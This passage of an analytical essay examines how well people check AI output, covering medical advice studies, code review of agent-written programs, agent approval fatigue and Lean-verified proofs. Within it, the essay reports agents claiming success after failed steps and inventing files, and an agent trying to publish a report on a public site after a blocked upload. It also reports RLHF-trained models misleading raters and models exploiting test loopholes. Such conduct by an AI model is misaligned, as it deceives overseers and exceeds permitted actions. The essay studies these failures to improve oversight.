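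Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the supposed source made no significant difference. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought an AI had written it, but they followed it just as much. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they trust an AI may therefore learn little about whether they will defer to it.

The doctors' results varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, while another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Doctors felt less confident when they gave a wrong diagnosis, so some had doubts but followed the advice anyway. The experiment had no group without advice, so doctors may have made some of these errors on their own.

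These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but the evidence from other experiments is more mixed. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reused the materials but included only correct advice, and found that doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion shifted their doses significantly, while information about what other doctors had prescribed did not.

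That last comparison is less clear than it sounds, because a record of other doctors' doses is a different kind of information from a recommendation. Also, one effect can be statistically significant and another not, even if the difference between them is due to chance. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* still described the influence of the source as unsettled in August 2026. Gaube's experiment also used short, fixed advice, so it can't show whether people treat a chatbot's arguments differently from a colleague's.

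The objection affects what we call the problem more than how useful the physician is as a checker. If she accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis despite the antibodies, she shows automation bias even if she would have believed a colleague too, and the hospital can't count on her to catch the error either way.

Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after examining the case themselves, whereas a program may present its answer before they have looked. Wrong advice from an AI could therefore cause a hospital more trouble than wrong advice from colleagues, even if doctors are equally likely to believe both.

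### A chatbot in two Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors with real patients. Between February and April 2025, the trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist that included a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Some patients had help from staff in using it, which made little difference.

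The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Patients who had used the chatbot also found communicating with their doctor easier.

To test whether the doctors were adopting the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues randomly sampled 876 clinical notes. They trained a program to distinguish notes about patients who had used the chatbot from notes about those who had not, and it did no better than chance. The two groups of notes also did not differ significantly in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. The researchers called this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

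That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had the doctors read the reports on the patients' phones so that they couldn't copy text into the notes. But doctors can adopt a diagnosis without copying its wording, and if the chatbot suggests the diagnosis they would have reached anyway, the notes will look the same whether or not they thought the case through.

Other results from the trial suggest the reports did influence some doctors. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Reviewers found that the chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's notes in 66.7% of the cases they examined and disagreed in less than 6%. In the remaining cases, the doctor had written nothing to compare.

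When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it was compatible with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. This could be because the chatbot was accurate, because the doctors deferred to it, or both. Tao and colleagues can't tell which, because their chatbot, unlike the AI in the Spanish simulation, didn't produce hidden diagnoses for patients in the comparison group.

### Why the clinic and the experiment may differ

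Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Dratsch and Qazi planted errors in 30% to 50% of the test cases and looked at what happened when the advice was wrong, while Tao and colleagues planted none and looked at all the notes together. If the chatbot gave a wrong diagnosis for 3% of patients and the doctors accepted every one, only about 17 of the 576 sampled notes from its users would be affected, too few for the comparison to detect.

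There are also reasons to expect doctors to check better in a clinic. A specialist who doubts the report can question the patient and get evidence that didn't come from the chatbot. She also has a real patient to protect and may have to answer for a mistake. But her consultation lasts only a few minutes, while Qazi's physicians had twelve and a half minutes for each case. We can't tell from these studies which differences matter more.

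Doctors may also resist AI advice more than the experiments with planted errors suggest. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The researchers suggested that physicians might have asked it poor questions, or dismissed its correct answers when these contradicted their first impressions.

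Hospitals could resolve much of this by running an AI on every case and showing its advice to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. When tests later revealed the right diagnosis, researchers could compare how often each half had made the same errors as the AI. They would not need to plant wrong advice, but they would need very many patients if the AI was usually right.

Without such measurement, a system's poor performance can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard for them to judge how well a system works across a hospital.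 These figures measure the program's errors, not how often clinicians acted on them.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Relying on AI may also affect how doctors work without it. The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine is the Polish colonoscopy study that Doctorow's book mentions. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

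Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The margin of error on this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and statistical adjustment for other factors did not remove it.

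The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Sánchez lists other possible causes of the fall, including an existing trend, seasonal variation and differences between the patients. A change in how the centres organised their work could also have contributed. If doctors had more procedures to get through, they might have searched less carefully, which would support the workplace explanation rather than deskilling.

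Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to a program that marks suspicious areas may search less actively when it is off, even if she could still recognise every adenoma she looked at. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Researchers could distinguish the two by tracking the doctors' detection rates after withdrawing the AI.

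Either change would make a doctor worse at checking an AI's work. To find an adenoma that the program has missed, she has to search actively and recognise it, just as she would without the program. The pilots in Casner's simulator had mostly kept their manual flying skills but had more trouble recognising a failed instrument, so the abilities that people need for checking may be among those most at risk.

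This loss must be weighed against what AI adds when doctors use it. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose that AI raises a clinic's rate by 9 points when doctors use it and that their rate falls by 6 points when they don't. The clinic will find adenomas in more patients overall if it uses AI in more than 40% of procedures. This calculation counts all adenomas equally, although most of the extra adenomas found in the trial with the larger gain were small. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients went on to get cancer.

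Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found direct evidence on loss of skill only in the Polish study, so the result is still an early warning about one procedure in one country. To confirm it, other hospitals would need to find the same fall, preferably after randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI.

Bainbridge also worried about people who never learn to do the work by hand. Bihorac describes a relevant trial with medical students in China. Some students could ask an AI for answers while they practised on cases, some used an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and some had no AI. A week after AI access ended, all the students tried to diagnose the same difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had no AI.

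This is evidence against the idea that any help from AI leaves students worse prepared, since students who could ask it for answers did at least as well as those without AI help. The kind of help may have mattered more. But the study has results for only 389 of the 496 students assigned to groups. It also tested them on a single case after a week, whereas a junior doctor may work with an AI for years before she has to notice that it is wrong.

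## Can a careful checker see the error at all? Code, agents and proofs

A physician who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis may have skipped the blood test that contradicts it, or she may have read the result without knowing what it meant. More time or rest could help with the first problem, but the second requires more knowledge or evidence that is easier to interpret. Most of the medical experiments recorded only the doctors' final answers, so we can't tell from them which failure was more common. Programming is easier to study because researchers can log every test a programmer runs and work out whether it could have exposed the error.

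### Where 71 checks went wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short programming tasks each to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. An AI agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it contained a *silent defect*, an error that passes the visible checks and that people find only by deeper inspection. In the other two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

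Participants' work had to pass the automatic checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when they were satisfied.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The logs show what happened in the other 43.

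| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond the required checks. In another 28, people did extra checks, but in ways that did not expose the defect.

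In one task, for example, the agent had to write a program to work out what each member of a club owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. A correct program ignores a cancelled charge and subtracts a refund, but the agent's program ignored both. If a member pays $60 and later gets a $60 refund, her total should be zero, but the program makes it $60. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this error. Testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not show it either, because the program handles cancellations correctly. To catch the error by testing, participants had to think to try a refund, know the correct total, and notice that the program gave a different one. They could also find it by reading the code that deals with refunds.

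Nine of the 12 people given this defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a room-booking task, where the program merged two classes if one ended just as the next began. Refunds may come to mind when people think about bills, while the boundary between two bookings is easier to overlook. The overall success rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

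They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed, compared with 5.8 on those they didn't fix. Some of that time must have gone into repairing the code after they found the fault, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have been enough to fix the rest. People who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and an employer who measured keystrokes would miss this work.

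Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference.

### What a visible failure does

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks, which more than 90% did in both rounds, but they aimed them better and more often recognised what they had found. One participant concluded from the feedback that the questions might contain a trap. Practice may also have helped, because the study had no comparison group that went without feedback.

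A failed check had a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people check more after noticing a failure and less after each success. But the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. When the researchers ignored the gap between the tasks, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

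The study gives some support to the attention explanation, but most of the failures need a different one. A person can have enough time, make an honest effort and still not know what to test. They are rubber-stamping if their check can't reveal anything new, as when they rerun an example that has already passed. Testing cancellations was not rubber-stamping, because it could have revealed an error, although it couldn't have revealed the actual one.

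Real programmers may do better or worse than these participants. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a good agent at work. But they had no stake in the product, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Nobody wrote the same programs without AI, so we don't know how many of these defects the participants would have introduced themselves.

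### When the work is longer than a function

Each task in that study involved a single function. An agent that works for hours may change dozens of files, and the person approving the result has to decide where to look before she can think of a test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design and use agents makes real oversight progressively harder.

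Mitchell and colleagues start with how much a supervisor has to check. Someone supervising a program that predicts risk has one score to question, while someone supervising an agent has its plan, its reasoning, the tools it uses, the instructions it gives them and whatever they return, all of which can appear faster than she can read. She is usually also the user, with her own work to finish, so she relies on shortcuts. They cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

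These shortcuts fail when the agent's account is wrong. Some agents have reported success after a step failed, or invented a file they could not find. The product's design encourages an overseer to read only the final summary, because the summary is short and fluent and the record of the agent's actions is long and scattered.

Mitchell and colleagues add Bainbridge's point about lost skill, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer".

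They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan she has to keep track of. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help only a person who still has the attention and skill to use them, and that an explanation can be wrong. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that laws and safety policies rely on oversight now, and that nobody has yet shown an AI reliable enough to work without it.

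The argument about volume is the strongest, because nobody can closely read a day's work from several agents in an afternoon, however skilled she is. The claim that overseeing damages the overseer is less certain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports or from studies of other uses of AI, such as a brain-activity study of people writing essays. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did, and the overall share of defects fixed rose after participants saw their results. The experiment was too small and short to rule out a slow loss of skill, but it suggests that overseers may also learn from the job if somebody tells them what they missed.

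### What people approve

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure from the company of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't looking, because if 97% of the commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The increase could mean that people have become less careful, that the agent makes better requests, or both.

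The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do not approve everything. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user is the best judge of whether she wants that. A single command may be hard to judge without knowing what it will affect. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. To catch the problem, a user reviewing that request would have had to notice where the report was going. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% does not measure how often they detect errors.

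Anthropic measured detection more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). The company's automatic reviewer, a separate AI system that blocks actions it classifies as risky, stopped 937 (89%).

Fatigue explains only part of this. Even early in a session, testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and that fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may not have read the commands, or they may have read them and not cared, since a dangerous command in the test environment could not hurt them or their employer. On the cost-benefit rule, they had little reason to check.

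The automatic reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of them (5%), a lower rate than for the rest. If that is typical, a company that has a person check what an automatic filter lets through can't assume that the person will catch their usual share of dangerous commands.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends manual review for changes to important live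 systems.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These users had decided in advance not to be asked for approval, whereas the testers may have been inattentive.

### Training on approval

People's approvals can also shape how the next model behaves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers or choose between them, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This training rewards answers that look correct to the rater, even if they are wrong.

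Suppose a developer rewarded an agent whenever a participant in Dissanayake's study accepted its code without correcting it. Going by the results, correct code would nearly always earn the reward, code that visibly failed would almost never earn it, and code with a silent defect would earn it about 60% of the time. An agent that couldn't write the correct program would do best by writing one whose faults don't show. Nobody has to intend this, and the agent doesn't need a goal of deceiving anyone, because training removes only the errors that people notice.

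Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval, then had people judge the answers within three to ten minutes. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. These models were far weaker than today's, and the time limits made thorough checking difficult.

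Mitchell and colleagues cite two later studies that bear on parts of this process. In one, people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. The other found real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs drifted away from reality, although the users rated the conversations favourably. People can therefore give high ratings to responses that mislead them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents could create a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed plans, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and later agents produce more plans of that kind. They present this loop as a possibility, and the studies they cite do not measure whether training on approval has made current agents' errors harder to find. Repeating Wen's comparison on a modern agent before and after such training would test this directly.

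Developers now also train models on automatic tests, whose results don't depend on how fluently a model explains its work. This helps where the tests cover everything that matters, but otherwise a model can learn to pass the tests without meeting the requirement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. A reviewer who takes a passed test as proof of good work may therefore be relying on a test that the model has learned to exploit.

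### When a computer checks every step

People can check a long mathematical proof without reading all of it if they or an AI system write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel does this checking. It accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so neither fatigue nor the quality of the writing affects the result.

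This matters because AI systems now write proofs far too long for people to read. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that checking the proof failed on an ordinary computer, which ran out of memory, but succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores that Anthropic provided. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches.

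A person still has to read what the computer has proved. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version states the same for all "natural numbers". This version looks right but is false and unprovable, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

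The more dangerous mistake is a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the sum of the primes to equal the target, the altered statement requires the sum minus the target to equal zero. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered statement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks because it established the statement as written, even though that statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

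Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the Lean translation of ten AI results has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. But a short statement can depend on long definitions. Xena reports that stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of new code. The statement of the theorem classifying finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

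People also have to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. Xena counted 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" and looks no further could still be misled, much as Dissanayake's participants were when the automatic checks passed.

### What was left for five physicists

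The most prominent case is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The ordinary written version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). A committee of five experts began with the Lean version and reported on November 3 that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statement matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

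*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a later statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), says that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its result was a little too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them.

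Unlike many of Dissanayake's participants, the committee saw that the supplied test did not cover everything that mattered and worked out what a sufficient test would be. Few people could have done this. Because of Lean, the committee did not have to follow every step, but its members still needed to know what makes something a Yang–Mills theory.

They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A kernel can't detect that, because it checks only the logic of the proof. It also can't show whether a theorem is important or help readers understand why it is true.

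The review took time, and mathematicians and physicists disagreed about whether the committee should keep the material private in the meantime. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. Anyone can now check the Lean proofs by computer, but experts still have to do the rest of the checking.

### How much ordinary work is like a proof

A task resembles machine-checked mathematics if someone can state exactly what a correct result is, in a form much shorter than the work itself, and a computer can test the result without relying on the AI's account. Some ordinary software comes close. The billing program in Dissanayake's study had a simple rule that the total is the approved charges minus the refunds. Once a programmer writes that down, a computer can test the program on thousands of random lists of charges, or an AI can prove that the program always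 follows the rule. Such proofs used to be written by hand, which cost too much for most software, but AI is making them cheaper.

The task brief gave participants the requirements, but many of them lacked a way to turn each one into a test. A team that wrote a test for every requirement would have caught the refund error without anyone having to think of it while reading the code. The team would still miss any requirement that nobody had written down. For much software, people discover what they want only when they see a version that does something else. A program can also meet its specification and still be confusing to use.

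Insurance claims are harder to check automatically. A computer can apply a clear policy rule, such as a limit on the amount payable, but no formal rule can tell whether a pipe burst overnight or leaked for months. Someone has to weigh the plumber's report against the other evidence. Part of the checking can still be automated. The insurer could require the AI to give a page number and an exact quotation for every fact in its summary, and an ordinary program could confirm that the words appear on that page. The handler would then have a few passages to judge instead of 60 pages. She would know that the quotations were real, but not whether the AI had left out something more important, such as the date on page 41.

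The freelancer's reading list for Hearst would have been even easier to check, since a program can look up whether each book exists, though that wouldn't show whether a book is a good choice for the summer. Medical diagnosis is near the other extreme. A later test may show who was right, but usually after the doctor has had to decide.

Many jobs are therefore a mixture, and employers can often automate the mechanical part of the check. The person is left with fewer questions, but these need the most knowledge of the subject. She also has to remember that a row of passed tests doesn't mean the difficult part is done. If the AI writes the specification as well as the work, someone who understands the purpose has to read the specification as carefully as the committee read OpenAI's first theorem. A reviewer with a quota of changes to approve may not have time to do that.

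## How much do workload, quotas and blame explain?

The workplace, attention and cost-benefit explanations predict different things when someone changes the conditions a checker works under.

| Explanation | If the workload falls | If the employer rewards people for finding errors | If nobody presses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | They catch many more errors and go on doing so | Little changes while the quota stays | They check properly |
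| Attention | They catch more at first, then slip back as the machine proves reliable | They improve somewhat | They still miss errors |
| Cost-benefit | They check more, because a check costs them less | They check more, sometimes where it isn't needed | They check if they have something to lose |

Reducing the workload is the weakest of these tests in the short run, because all three explanations predict some improvement. People in Parasuraman's simulator caught nearly every failure when watching the gauges was their only task. Offering rewards or studying settings without time pressure distinguishes the explanations better.

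### Students with nobody hurrying them

The 80 students in the 1999 flight simulation took part for course credit and had no employer or quota. Even so, those with a computer aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than those without one. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that both groups had to steer, follow a map and watch gauges, and that the students without the aid noticed almost every event. The workload therefore can't account for the difference.

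The students with the aid do not seem to have used the attention they saved for anything else. They steered no better than the others and reported putting in as much effort. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so they had good reason to check the gauges.

A defender of the cost-benefit explanation can reply that the students lost nothing by missing an event. Students with the aid also responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for students without it, though they would have done better still if they had also checked it.

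Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with advice from an AI. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been right. A time limit did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the experts lean further towards the wrong advice. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on frequency.

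Time pressure plays a larger role in people's accounts of their own behaviour. Participants told Dissanayake and colleagues that under time pressure they cared more about finishing a task than about understanding how the AI had done it. They also said they checked less when the stakes were low, the task was dull or the AI had kept succeeding, so their accounts support all three explanations. These accounts are limited evidence, because some participants didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking.

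### Answering for accuracy or for speed

In a second simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for how fast they responded and some for how well they steered. A comparison group was not held accountable for anything. Students who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or steering did not bring the same benefit.

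Everyone did the same tasks, so this improvement did not require a lighter workload. It suggests that people focus partly on what they expect to be asked about. An employer who measures only how many items a checker gets through therefore holds the checker accountable for the wrong thing, even if the target leaves enough time to check.

The result was less encouraging with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also made some of their 25 airline pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often. Perhaps most pilots already felt responsible for the aircraft, so the researchers' instruction added little. Or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable, in which case the feeling may not cause the checking.

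Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it makes people think harder mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion, and when they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, whose own view they don't know, and who cares how they reached the decision. The blame that falls on a person in a moral crumple zone meets few of these conditions, because it comes after the harm and concerns the outcome. An insurer would meet more of them by telling a claims handler in advance that a specialist will go through five of her files with her every Friday than by sacking her for a wrong refusal.

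### What a bonus buys

Cash rewards have had mixed results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying people for accuracy made them less willing to rely on AI advice and improved their answers, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than they were without AI. This matters for checkers, who should pass cases they can't judge to someone who can.

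*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested whether a bonus made people more accurate at verifying facts. Without AI assistance, they were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus made no significant difference with AI assistance either. It may not have helped because the raters were already trying hard, or because they lacked the knowledge to do better.

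The effect was far larger in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), where people could earn a bonus by solving a task themselves. When the bonus was available regardless of how confident the AI was, a measure of their reliance on the AI fell from 0.505 to 0.130. But it also fell, from 0.734 to 0.297, on tasks where the AI was better than people. One participant admitted solving tasks without the AI to get the bonus, even when its recommendation was right. Under a second scheme, reliance on tasks where the AI was better fell only to 0.523.

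These people responded to incentives much as the cost-benefit explanation predicts, but they did so by acting more independently, which did not necessarily make them more accurate. If the insurer paid its handler $20 for every recommendation she overturned, she would overturn more of them, including some that were correct.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed refusals in batches. They used a system called PxDx, which was more than a decade old and much simpler than current AI. It compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and sent claims that did not match to a company doctor for refusal.

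According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 rejections took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions. The company says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the refusal. Cigna's list does not explicitly include the patient's medical records, which former employees say the doctors never saw.

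ProPublica also reported that one Cigna doctor's record showed 121,000 refusals in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This rough upper limit does not depend on the disputed average. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about these numbers, so the limit does depend on the accuracy of the internal spreadsheet and of the former doctors who explained it.

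If the average was 1.2 seconds, however, those 121,000 refusals took the doctor only about 40 hours in two months. She might have been able to spend several times as long on each and still keep up. A slower pace would not have helped much if, as the former employees said, she did not have the patient's file in front of her.

Cigna used this arrangement to save money. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about what many of these claims were worth, so Cigna used to pay them without review. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A full review of each claim would have cost more than that. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would seldom have to pay a claim it had wrongly refused.

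If the former employees are right, a reasonable way for the company to save money made it impossible for the doctor to review the cases. The workplace and cost-benefit explanations describe the same arrangement, first from the doctor's position and then from the company's. Cigna also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which is closer to holding them accountable for speed than for accuracy.

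None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. In the case ProPublica followed most closely, an independent reviewer decided that a $350 vitamin D test had been medically necessary, seven months after the patient had it, but one reversal is very weak evidence about the other claims.

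In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their plans but let them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a timetable that runs to March 2027 for arguments about whether the case can go ahead on behalf of other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. As of August 2026, neither court had ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

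### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a car Uber was using to test an automated driving system in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, and nobody was hurrying her. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in an emergency. The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

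The board also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little to keep its operators attentive. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and although a camera recorded the operator, supervisors rarely looked at the video.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Police said she was watching a television programme, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been reading work messages. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

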